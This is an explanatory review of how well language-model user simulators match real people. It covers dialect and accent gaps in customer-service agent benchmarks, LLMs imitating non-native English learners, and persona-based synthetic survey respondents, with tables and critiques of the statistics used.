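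This matters a lot for the dialect gap, but the published breakdown of who was to blame doesn't separate the groups. If the agent misread AAVE speakers more often, real customers who speak AAVE could get worse service too. If the AAVE speakers in this sample followed the instructions less closely, the gap might be weak evidence about customers dealing with their own purchases. Someone could settle much of this by reading both groups' failed conversations without knowing which group each came from.

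The researchers' other counts don't reveal a cause either:

| | Simulated users | SAE speakers | AAVE speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turns per conversation | 16.2 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Words per user turn | 13.4 | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| User turns with a question | 18.8% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| User turns with a politeness marker | 39.2% | 19.1% | 19.7% |

The simulated customer was much too polite and asked too many questions, but by nearly the same margin for both groups, so these habits can't explain why its results fit one group better. The counts don't cover grammar, vocabulary or how clearly people stated a detail.

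The finding is about people who describe themselves as AAVE speakers, and we don't know how much AAVE they typed. The researchers asked people which option best described their everyday English, and kept White participants who chose mostly SAE and Black participants who chose mostly AAVE. Someone who speaks AAVE at home may well write to a shop in standard English. The researchers also left out Black SAE speakers and people who mix the two, so we can't separate dialect from race or from anything correlated with race among Prolific's participants.

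### One simulated customer for every group

The simulated results were the same for every group, so any difference in calibration error between groups comes from the human results. If a simulated customer matched SAE speakers perfectly but the agent often misread AAVE, the calibration error would be zero for SAE speakers and high for AAVE speakers, and the best remedy would be to fix the agent. Calibration error can come from poor simulation, poor service or both, so a developer can't tell from a high value for one group which to work on.

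In this experiment, the higher calibration error for AAVE speakers largely reflects their lower success rate. There were three tasks at each level of simulated success, so the simulated average was 50%. The real averages were 50.6% for SAE speakers and 39.4% for AAVE speakers. If the levels carry about equal weight, the calibration error for SAE speakers is about 6 points of overstated success and 6 of understated success. For AAVE speakers, it's about 15 points of overstatement and 5 of understatement. The extra error is all overstatement, as one would expect if the agent simply succeeded less often with these participants. The higher calibration error and the lower success rate therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

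A developer who relies on this simulation's success rate will still overestimate the success rate for AAVE speakers, whatever the cause. But the result doesn't show that GPT-4o is worse at imitating AAVE speakers, because nobody asked it to imitate them.

The close match for SAE speakers also depends on the choice of tasks. Seshadri and colleagues picked equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, whereas the full retail test is easier, with a simulated success rate of 67.8%. In every country, success rates on the easiest tasks were higher with simulated customers than with real ones. On the full test, the simulated score could therefore be too high for SAE speakers as well. That would fit what Zhou, Sun and colleagues found with a mostly native-speaking American sample.

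The choice of simulator affects the agent's success rate nearly as much as the dialect gap does. On all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a range of almost 9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be a more capable customer, or its training data may have included the tasks. Swapping simulators changes the overall score, but it can't show whether the agent does worse with one group, because none of these simulators represents a group.

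### Difficulty levels from five runs

Five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty well. A task with a true success rate of 30% has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five runs and being counted as a 0% task. A task with a true rate of 80% passes all five about a third of the time. The bottom and top levels will therefore both include some tasks that sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

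This weakens one of the study's main findings, that simulated users understate success on the hardest tasks. American participants got the agent to succeed on 30.8% of the tasks at the 0% level, where it had failed all five runs with the simulated customer. But the simulated customer would also score above 0% if those tasks were run again. If all true success rates were equally common among the tasks, those that failed five times out of five would succeed about 14% of the time in new runs, so nearly half of the apparent error could be noise. Simulated success on the easiest tasks would likewise fall in new runs, so noise could also explain part of the overstatement there.

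Noise is a weaker explanation for the overstatement on moderately difficult tasks. At the 60% level, the agent succeeded in 39.0% of conversations with Americans, while noise would lower the simulated rate only to about 57% on the same assumption. However, this result is based on only three tasks.

Noisy levels have little effect on the comparison of success rates between groups, because everyone drew from the same 18 tasks and any labelling errors were the same for all groups. For this reason, and because it draws on more than 200 people, the 11-point gap between SAE and AAVE speakers is the most reliable result in the study.

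### Two attempts at a repair

Seshadri and colleagues tried to improve the simulated customer in two ways. First, they told it to use words like "please" and "sorry" no more than once or twice in a conversation. Second, they gave it a national identity, with prompts such as "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India", using Nairobi for Kenya and Lagos for Nigeria. Each time, they ran the 18 tasks five more times, sorted them into new difficulty levels, and compared the results with the original human conversations. These are the changes in calibration error for participants aged 18 to 34, where a negative number is an improvement:

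| Group | Less politeness | National name and city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE speakers | −5.0 | not tested |
| AAVE speakers | −2.6 | not tested |
| India | −6.2 | −7.9 |
| Kenya | −4.2 | +8.6 |
| Nigeria | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Across all ages, reducing politeness improved calibration by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and worsened it by 2.4 for SAE speakers. The results by age don't support the idea that excess politeness made the simulation fit AAVE speakers badly, though the overall figures might suggest it. In the youngest groups, calibration improved more for SAE speakers than for AAVE speakers, and for the oldest AAVE speakers it improved by only 0.3 points.

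It isn't clear that either prompt had much effect. Reducing politeness lowered the simulated success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%, or from 45 successful conversations out of 90 to 42. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers take as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. But a task with a true success rate of 50% would change level three times out of four if it were rerun with the same prompt, and even a task with a true rate of 10% would do so more than half the time. Rerunning all 18 tasks with the same prompt would therefore move about eleven of them, unless many were nearly certain to pass or fail.

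The calibration error changes when tasks change levels, even though no person behaved differently, and this can be misleading. With Indian names, the simulated success rate rose to 55.6%, further from the real Indian rate, which was below 50%, yet the calibration error fell by 7.9 points. The researchers found no obvious differences in language or cultural references between the simulated Indians, Kenyans and Nigerians, so the error probably fell more because the tasks were regrouped than because the simulation imitated Indian customers better. Running the original prompt again would have shown how much the calibration error varies when the prompt stays the same.

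A later attempt, *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), gives the simulator numerical profiles learned from individual users. This simulator was better calibrated than the alternatives on two human studies, but its calibration was still imperfect.

### Does the wording itself make an agent fail?

Researchers can separate the effect of a dialect from other differences between speakers by keeping a request the same and changing only how it's written. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), AAVE speakers rewrote more than 1,200 questions from seven standard reasoning tests. Because the correct answers stay the same, a lower score on the rewritten questions can't come from a difference in what people wanted. However, the study tested only single questions, without an agent or a conversation.

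In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to email assistants running on GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer model than GPT-4o. Software rewrote each request by applying grammatical rules documented for four varieties of English, and a language model checked that the meaning hadn't changed. In one of the three tests, the assistant answers questions about an email archive. In the other two, ToolTalk and WorkBench, it has to use tools, as in τ-bench.

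| | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success with original wording | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Change with Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Change with Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Change with Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Change with Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Seven of the 12 changes are statistically significant without correcting for multiple comparisons: all four for email questions, the Indian and Singaporean ones on ToolTalk, and the Singaporean one on WorkBench. So wording alone can make a recent agent fail, though the size of the effect varies a lot by task. A better model isn't necessarily more robust, since GPT-5.6 Terra got significantly worse in six of the eight dialect comparisons on the first two tests, while the weaker Kimi K2.6 did so in none.

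The experiment's results don't apply directly to the AAVE gap, because it didn't include AAVE and its software added dialect features at the highest density it could, which Chen and colleagues describe as a deliberate worst case. Dialect features are much less dense in real speech. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), a linguist marked five grammatical features of AAVE in 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews. Each feature appeared in only 2% to 6% of turns, and 37 excerpts contained none of them. The speakers were talking to a Black interviewer they knew well, so typed messages to a shop probably contain even fewer of these features.

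That makes it doubtful that grammar alone lowered the success rate by 11 points in τ-bench. But rule-based rewriting can also understate the problem, because people who write in a dialect change things that a list of grammatical rules leaves out. De Timmerman and colleagues cite an experiment in which questions rewritten by AAVE speakers lowered models' scores considerably more than questions rewritten by rule.

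Indirectness is another possible explanation. When Chen and colleagues turned direct requests into hints, success on ToolTalk fell by 22.4 points, more than with any dialect. Very formal wording lowered it by 13.9 points. If two groups of customers differ in how directly they ask for things, an agent could serve one of them much worse even if their messages are equally long and polite. However, indirectness doesn't fully fit the AAVE gap, because indirect requests mainly made agents leave out required actions, while the extra failures with AAVE speakers were mostly wrong details.

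If dialect contributes to the gap, a simulator that writes only standard English will miss that part of it. Teaching it to write in other dialects looks difficult. In the interview study, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on recognised the five AAVE features well, scoring 0.91 on a measure where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But when asked to write the next turn of the same conversations, it used less AAVE than the real speakers or either of the other two model set-ups did. Asking for the dialect also has risks. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that models attempting AAVE often get the grammar wrong and reinforce stereotypes.

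### Accents on the phone

Accent is a further problem in spoken conversations. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) adapts τ-bench's successor to test phone agents, with a language model writing the caller's words and a speech synthesiser reading them out. On retail tasks, replacing American voices with a range of accents lowered average success from 55% to 44%. Success fell from 48% to 30% for xAI's agent, from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's, and from 45% to 44% for Google's.

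*EVA-Bench* (2026) found a similar average loss of 10 points in agents that convert speech to text before passing it to a language model, but no significant loss of accuracy in agents that process the sound directly. The type of system can't be the whole explanation, because the xAI and OpenAI agents that did badly in *τ-Voice* also process sound directly.

Ray and colleagues call their accent results indicative because the voices were synthetic. Their simulated callers were also more patient than real ones and had perfect memories. Callers with different accents all chose words the way GPT-4.1 does, so the test can't show whether agents misunderstand the wording that different groups use. It can show whether agents mishear people, which was a serious problem. In the failed calls the researchers examined, the most common obstacle was confirming the caller's identity. Agents got names and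 email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and couldn't go on to the request.

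## Can a language model imitate a non-native speaker of English?

Language models can imitate some features of non-native English, and a recent one makes mistakes about as often as real learners do. They are much worse at imitating what a learner fails to understand, and there is little evidence on whether they use an assistant the way a learner would.

Suppose an agent asks a customer who is a non-native speaker of English whether she wants her refund on her card or as store credit. If she doesn't know the phrase "store credit", she might answer "yes", and the agent might pick the wrong one. A simulated customer could write "I want return this lamp", which looks like a learner's English, and still understand the question. To stand in for her, a simulator has to match the form of her English, what she understands, and how she uses an assistant. Her use of an assistant includes whether she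 keeps her requests short, switches to her own language, asks what a word means, or accepts a wrong answer.

### Seven first languages and eight features

In *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) prompted five models to speak English like someone whose first language was Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Thai or Urdu. They compared the form of the models' English with that of interview transcripts from ICNALE, a public collection of English produced by Asian learners.

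The prompt gave the model a lot of help. It included a conversation in the learner's first language with an English translation, notes on that language's grammar and politeness, and a sample of a learner's English. It also asked for mistakes such as "He have" and roundabout descriptions such as "thing for fixing paper" for "stapler". The model then wrote both sides of a 20-turn conversation, so its learner never had to respond to anyone else's words.

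The comparison covers eight features: number agreement, tense agreement, subject-verb agreement, modal verbs such as "might", quantifiers and numerals, common word pairings such as "drive a car", reference words such as "she", and speech acts such as requests. GPT-4o marked each occurrence. Three reviewers checked 15% of the dialogues and found its annotations 84.1% accurate.

Gao and colleagues measured how often each feature occurs, not whether the speaker used it correctly, so that they could capture avoidance. A learner who isn't sure how to use "might" can say "maybe" every time, which produces no mistakes but fewer modal verbs. An imitation would miss this if it made plausible mistakes but used modal verbs as often as a native speaker.

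Their measure uses mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is how much a speaker's first language helps to predict their use of an English feature:

*d* = *I*(*X*; *Y* | *D*) − *I*(*X*′; *Y* | *D*)

*Y* is the use of the feature, *D* is the English the speaker has encountered, *X* is a real learner's first-language knowledge, and *X*′ is the model's counterpart. Taken literally, the formula would give zero if the first language affected people and the model equally strongly but in different ways. In the experiments, though, Gao and colleagues treat *d* as a distance between two distributions of feature use, where smaller means more alike. They calculated it with and without the first-language information in the prompt. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, with the distance without that information first:

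| First language | Features that moved closer to real learners | Subject-verb agreement | Reference words | Quantifiers and numerals | Speech acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cantonese | 5 of 8 | 0.326 → 0.045 | 0.449 → 0.138 | 0.136 → 0.367 | 0.817 → 0.373 |
| Japanese | 7 of 8 | 0.685 → 0.160 | 0.695 → 0.183 | 0.090 → 0.104 | 1.894 → 1.154 |
| Korean | 7 of 8 | 0.394 → 0.136 | 0.542 → 0.321 | 0.017 → 0.094 | 2.268 → 1.241 |
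| Malay | 7 of 8 | 0.369 → 0.062 | 0.438 → 0.164 | 0.022 → 0.113 | 1.184 → 0.771 |
| Mandarin | 7 of 8 | 0.455 → 0.133 | 0.530 → 0.261 | 0.028 → 0.070 | 1.175 → 0.618 |
| Thai | 6 of 8 | 0.589 → 0.311 | 0.625 → 0.504 | 0.024 → 0.182 | 1.099 → 0.561 |
| Urdu | 6 of 8 | 0.291 → 0.057 | 0.529 → 0.205 | 0.052 → 0.251 | 0.822 → 0.311 |

In total, 45 of the 56 distances shrank, but only 31 did with Llama 3 8B, the smallest model. GPT-4o's use of quantifiers and numerals moved further from that of real learners in every language. Gao and colleagues suggest that models leave out words like "some" because conversational English often does. That could explain a large distance, but not why it grew when the prompt described the first language. A model told to make mistakes may have dropped too many of these words.

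Speech acts remained the worst match for all seven languages, which is a problem for user simulation because users mostly ask questions and make requests. Some of the mismatch may come from the setting, since the real learners were answering an interviewer while many of the simulated ones were chatting with friends or shop assistants.

Word order is one example of transfer, the influence of a first language on a second. Urdu normally puts the verb at the end of a sentence, and GPT-4o used this order in "Lahore University I study". But in a longer sample conversation that Gao and colleagues published, a simulated Urdu speaker says "I study at Lahore University", in standard English word order. They support the verb-final sentence with earlier research on Urdu speakers, not a matching sentence from the interviews, so we can't tell how often a real speaker would say it.

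### Mistakes at about the right rate

*Dango* (Matta, Huang et al., 2026) adapted the same prompting method for Japanese speakers and measured mistakes as well as the frequency of each feature. It compared models' English translations of Japanese sentences with essays by Japanese learners. GPT-4o came closest to the learners in how often it used each feature, but it made far too many mistakes. On a scale from 0 (identical error rates) to 1 (no overlap), it scored 0.53 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.19.

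So a model can score well on Gao and colleagues' frequency measure and still sound like a much weaker speaker than the people it imitates. GPT-5.5 largely avoids this problem, at least for translated sentences and one first language.

Matta and colleagues also trained a small model, Dango, on Japanese text with most of the English filtered out, then on about 9,000 textbook-style English lessons. It scored 0.25 against Japanese learners, 0.11 against Korean learners and 0.13 against Thai learners, where a lower score means a closer match. Matta and colleagues attribute the close match with Korean learners to the similarity between Korean and Japanese. But Thai has little in common with Japanese, so error rates like these may reflect a general level of English more than the influence of a particular first language.

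A simulated speaker's proficiency level may be hard to control. Gao and colleagues asked only for intermediate to upper-intermediate speakers. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted towards the middle levels when generating text for language learning. If simulated users drift the same way, they will misrepresent beginners, who probably have the most trouble with an agent.

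### Learners who understand too much

In Gao and colleagues' sample conversations, the simulated learners struggle to find words but understand almost everything the native speaker says. One simulated Mandarin speaker can't think of "statistics" and talks about "economy numbers" instead, then has no trouble once the other speaker supplies the word.

Reading tests show that it is hard to make a model understand less. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 793 questions from Cambridge English reading tests. GPT-5 answered 95.8% correctly under normal instructions and 95.7% when told to answer as a weak student. GPT-4.1 did slightly better as a weak student, with 92.2% correct compared with 91.9%.

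Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 42 models in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*. Only eight models scored in the right order when playing students of low, medium and high proficiency, and the average gap between high and low was 0.56 percentage points. The models matched real test-takers somewhat on which wrong answers people choose (a correlation of 0.32), but hardly at all on which wrong answers attract weaker rather than stronger readers (0.09).

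Both studies deliberately kept their descriptions of the student short. A prompt that specified a weak reader's misunderstandings might lower the scores, but the researcher would then be supplying those misunderstandings and would need data from real learners to choose them well.

Single questions may also understate the problem. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated children who were supposed to hold particular misconceptions about maths or science. In a subtraction exercise, 66.9% of the departures from the assigned profile involved knowledge or methods the child shouldn't have had. (Every conversation contained at least one departure, so this doesn't show how often simulated children go wrong.)

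Xu and colleagues then put the teachers' questions to the model again. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original child, broke the profile this often:

| | Question alone | After the original conversation | After a freshly generated conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtraction | 61.7% | 88.3% | 70.0% |
| Science | 21.6% | 37.3% | 33.3% |

Some of the increase is expected because all these cases came from conversations in which this model had already failed. But four of the five model set-ups failed least often on isolated questions. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason made it slightly worse in conversation. The experiment did not involve language learners, but a model imitating a learner of English also has to keep up a limited understanding for many turns.

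To simulate a person who lacks some knowledge, a model only has to produce what that person would say, and GPT-5.5's error rates suggest that this is possible for grammar. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "competence paradox", in which a model can't "unknow" what it has learned, so its expertise still shapes its answers when it plays a novice. That is too pessimistic as a general rule. Limited understanding is harder to imitate than faulty grammar, though, because the model has to work out at every turn what the person would have misread.

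As a remedy, *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing knowledge from the model itself instead of relying on a prompt. *StudentSim* (2026) proposes training each simulator on one real learner's data and scoring it on unseen records from the same learner.

### How learners use an assistant

Interviews between people are a poor guide to how learners talk to an AI system. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026), 78 university students of German looked for differences between two pictures, once with a classmate and once with a voice assistant. They took fewer but longer turns with the assistant. This was partly due to the particular assistant, which talked a lot despite instructions to say one or two sentences at a time. Still, a simulator that copied these students'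 conversations with classmates would get both the number and the length of turns wrong.

Some non-native speakers don't use English with AI systems at all. In *RealityTest* (2026), most participants whose main language was Hindi reported using AI systems in English, while Spanish speakers reported using Spanish. A language model writing in flawed English would therefore be a poor imitation of many Spanish-speaking users, even if the flaws were realistic.

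People with weaker English may also rely on AI more. *Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication* (2026) found that less proficient speakers used an AI speaking aid more often than proficient ones, and warns of a risk of reliance. But people can use an aid frequently without accepting its mistakes. None of these three studies measured whether learners accept wrong answers more than other users do, or ask for clarification less, and both habits could change an agent's success rate a lot.

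### How well assistants serve non-native users

Most of the recent evidence on answer quality comes from altered text, not real non-native users. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then collected answers from 34 open-weight models. Each one-point rise in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, went with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. Going from the lowest level to the highest on one aspect would therefore go with an answer 0.12 to 0.42 points better. Answers from a model ten times larger were about 0.21 points better.

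Zhou, Lin and Jurgens conclude that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities such as vocabulary and organisation, but their results only partly support this. Content (how relevant and developed the ideas are) and mechanics (which includes spelling and punctuation) had the largest effects. Grammar and vocabulary mattered less. A request with poor content can be vague about what the user wants, which would lead to a worse answer in any language. The study also covers only the first answer, so it can't show whether users would get what they needed after a follow-up.

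*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) likewise found that spelling errors hurt performance most, while phrasing typical of non-native speakers made no significant difference. The writer's first language may also matter. In *Trans-EnV* (2025), synthetic learner English lowered scores more when the simulated learner's first language was one that English speakers find hard to learn. Real messages often combine unusual phrasing with typing errors. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) found that the combined effect varied by task and model, so testing each separately isn't enough.

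Results from real users are more encouraging, though they concern language practice and communication rather than the accuracy of answers. Students in Scheinberg and colleagues' study picked up more sentence patterns from the AI partner than from their classmates, at least in the short term. Their satisfaction depended on how fluently they had spoken, not on how much they had learned. People who used the speaking aid felt more confident and reported less effort, though little changed for the most proficient.

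*Native Design Bias* (2024) tested real people's wording, collecting 12,519 annotations from 124 native and non-native speakers across ten datasets. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens cite it as evidence that models perform worse for non-native speakers. All its participants had at least a fairly high level of English, so it provides little evidence about beginners. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models performed worse for users with weaker English or less education, and worst for those with both. The models in both studies are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

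### Do realistic mistakes produce realistic failures?

None of these studies shows that an agent performs the same with a simulated learner as with a real one. A simulated learner that makes too many grammar mistakes could make the agent look worse than it is, while one that understands too much could make it look better. These errors could also cancel out, so that the success rate is right even though the simulated learner is unrealistic.

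The τ-bench results from India, Kenya and Nigeria can't show whether a language model can imitate non-native speakers in general, because the participants were proficient speakers from countries where English is widely used in schools and offices. A proper test would recruit people with a range of first languages and measured levels of English, and give them and matching simulators the same tasks. Researchers could then compare success rates at each level of difficulty and check whether the failed conversations contain the same misunderstandings. The participants would need instructions in their first language, because otherwise some would fail by misreading the task, and those failures wouldn't measure the agent's performance.

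## Does describing a person to a model reproduce the views of that person's group?

Describing a person to a model only partly reproduces the views of that person's group. When a model answers survey questions as a series of described Americans, its combined answers can come within a few percentage points of the public's overall answer to a familiar political question. It is much less accurate on newer questions and on the views of particular groups, and it relies on stereotypes.

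On 30 September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a large test that compared the answers of digital twins of real people with the results of high-quality opinion polls. Smith concludes that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins typically exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A company that relied on such twins could conclude that its customers' views depend mainly on their demographic group.

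### From a real person to a persona prompt

Researchers usually test this with a survey that real people have answered. For each respondent, software writes a persona prompt that tells the model to play a person with the respondent's reported traits, such as age, state, education and party. The model is then given the survey question and the answer scale, and it picks an answer. The researchers can compare each synthetic answer with the respondent's real one.

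Researchers can then check whether the model matches the whole population, each group, or each person. A model can pass one check and fail another. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a student dissertation from the London School of Economics, compared 600 people in the US and Egypt with synthetic versions of them generated by three models. The models reproduced the broad pattern of what people approved of, but their accuracy varied from question to question, and they matched individuals only to a limited degree. They did considerably worse for Egypt than for the US.

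Accuracy for individuals can look better than it is. If 70 out of 100 people support a policy, a model that answers "support" every time is right 70% of the time without using the personas at all. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, therefore also report the proportionate reduction in error:

PRE = (*E*₁ − *E*₂) / *E*₁

*E*₁ is the number of errors from always guessing the majority answer, and *E*₂ is the number of errors the model makes. In this example *E*₁ is 30. A model with 24 errors is right 76% of the time, but its PRE is only 0.2. A model that makes more errors than the majority guess has a negative PRE.

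### How a correct average can hide wrong groups

Suppose a town asks equal numbers of renters and homeowners whether it should allow taller buildings. These are invented results from the real survey and two simulations:

| | Renters in favour | Homeowners in favour | Everyone | Gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Simulation that exaggerates | 90% | 10% | 50% | 80 points |
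| Simulation that compresses | 52% | 48% | 50% | 4 points |

Both simulations match the overall figure exactly. A council that trusted the exaggerated one would expect renters and homeowners to disagree strongly, while the compressed one would suggest that owning a home makes almost no difference to people's views.

Flattening is a different error, in which a group's simulated members resemble each other too much. It can occur even when the group's average is correct. Suppose ten renters rate the proposal from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour) and answer 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, an average of 3.4. A simulation in which six renters answer 3 and four answer 4 has the same average, but it leaves out the two renters who object and the two who are strongly in favour.

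On a yes-or-no question, simulations that exaggerate differences between groups also tend to flatten disagreement within them. In the exaggerated simulation above, only 10% of renters disagree with their group's majority, compared with 40% in the real survey. So Pew's two findings, exaggerated group differences and near-universal answers, may partly reflect the same error.

This could happen because a model gives its best guess for each person. Suppose 60% of renters favour a policy and most homeowners oppose it. If the model is given only whether someone rents or owns, its best guess is "in favour" for every renter, which is right 60% of the time, and "against" for every homeowner. To match the real split among renters, it would have to answer "in favour" for a random 60% of them, but it would then be right about individual renters only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A simulation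 that predicts individuals as well as possible can therefore badly misrepresent the group, so a developer has to decide whether to predict individuals or reproduce the group's spread of views.

Asking the model for probabilities instead of a single answer avoids this problem but can cause the opposite one. A model with little information about how much renting matters may give every renter a probability of 52%, which shrinks the gap. The survey company Verasight used probabilities in a test on the 2026 US Senate elections and found that differences between groups were too small, whereas Pew found them too large. The different ways of getting answers from the model could plausibly explain the disagreement, though the two tests also used different questions and personas.

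Language models can make even a narrow professional group look too uniform. Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) compared a survey of 420 Silicon Valley programmers with synthetic versions from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek 3.2. The synthetic answers were plausible but tended to agree with one another.

### Stereotypes and rare combinations

Shor, Kennedy and Austin examined which parts of a persona models use by having 18 models predict answers to 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a US survey with more than 17,000 respondents. The models relied heavily on each person's party on every issue, and there was much less evidence that they accurately used anything else in the profile.

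Party helps predict Americans' political opinions, but a model that relies on it almost entirely will stereotype people. It will give a Black Republican, for instance, the answers of a typical Republican, however much her views differ from those of other party members. Shor and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans. This is a problem for the method because it is promoted partly as a way to represent people whom pollsters struggle to reach.

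The researchers also found that changing only the order of the facts in the persona, not the facts or their wording, could move the estimate of overall public opinion by 10 points or more. A real respondent's view of gun control doesn't depend on whether someone lists her age before her state. The result casts some doubt on the good scores in this field, since a researcher who tries several orders and keeps the one that fits best will overstate how well the method works on a new question.

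Verasight has also found large errors for minorities. Its first test, reported in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), found an average error of 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. The error for President Trump's approval rating was about 4 points. But according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, simulated answers for Black and Hispanic respondents in that test were off by about 15 points on average, and errors reached 30 points in small subgroups.

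Chance explains part of the largest errors. A survey of 100 people from an evenly split group will miss the true share by about 4 points on average, and a survey of 25 will miss it by about 8. A 30-point error in the smallest group is therefore weak evidence on its own. The 15-point average error is much harder to explain by chance, because chance alone would produce it only if the groups had about seven people each.

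### Early successes and the problem of memory

The idea became popular through a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues. They described thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies to a language model and asked how each had voted between 2012 and 2020. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that the model's answers matched the real votes 90% of the time. This was impressive for a model of the time, but votes are easier to predict from a profile than most survey answers, because most Americans with a party vote for its candidate.

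In a less encouraging study the same year, Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions of early models with those of US groups in Pew's surveys. They found that older adults, Mormons and widowed people were among the worst represented. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a researcher's notes on this literature, preference training made the match worse.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), Bisbee et al. had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo predict how warmly real survey respondents would feel about various social and political groups. The model got the averages about right, but its answers varied far less than people's. The researchers then estimated how each trait, such as age, related to these feelings, holding the other traits constant. The estimates from the synthetic data differed significantly from those from the human data in 48% of cases. The same prompt also gave different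 results over three months, as OpenAI updated the model.

The models in these studies are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. A more lasting problem is that a model's training data may cover the survey or election it is supposed to predict. Shor and colleagues chose 2021 because all their models' training data would cover it, which makes it hard to tell whether the models inferred the answers or recalled them. Recall may also explain why models do best on questions that pollsters ask constantly. In a later test, Verasight's twins came within about 2 points on Trump's approval and on which party people planned to vote for in Congress, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer questions.

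The 2026 Senate test removed the problem, because nobody knew the results yet. Verasight drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states from a detailed table of the electorate, which it had adjusted to fit the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The company fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with the polling averages from the same day:

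| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error across states, which gives large misses more weight. The lean accounts for most of the difference between the two methods. Without it, the typical errors would be about 6 points and 5 points. The lean may have arisen because the personas started from the 2024 electorate, while midterm elections usually go against the president's party. However, the polls leaned the same way.

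The polls had a modest advantage, picking one more correct winner across only 14 races. The synthetic respondents appear to have come fairly close to the polls, but on a question that suits them unusually well. Verasight calls elections arguably the best case for the method.

The group results were weaker. The synthetic respondents usually got the direction of group differences right, with a correlation of 0.79 with the CNN Voter Poll. But the correlation would be the same if the simulation halved every difference, so it doesn't show whether the sizes were right. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, for whom party and past vote give the model little information.

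### Does a richer description help?

If the problem is that a model knows only a few facts about each person, more facts should help. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains that this is the reasoning behind digital twins, since rich information about individuals could distinguish people whom a demographic persona would treat as the same.

The results so far are mixed. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes a study in which digital twins didn't yet reproduce the views of the people they represented. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that neither a newer model, GPT-5, nor additional personal data reliably improved accuracy, and its synthetic sample missed public opinion on an immigration question by 11.3 points. Shor and colleagues' results on party suggest that adding detail may also reduce accuracy if the model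 relies on one familiar cue and ignores the rest.

Interviews are the most promising source of detail. In a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, models given information from individual participants reproduced their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, with high accuracy. The researchers adjusted for people's inconsistency in their own answers. If a participant repeats 80% of her answers two weeks later, and the model matches 72% of her original ones, its normalised accuracy is 72/80, or 90%. This is fairer than expecting a perfect match, but the model still gets 28% of her answers wrong, so the normalised figure isn't the chance that any one answer is right.

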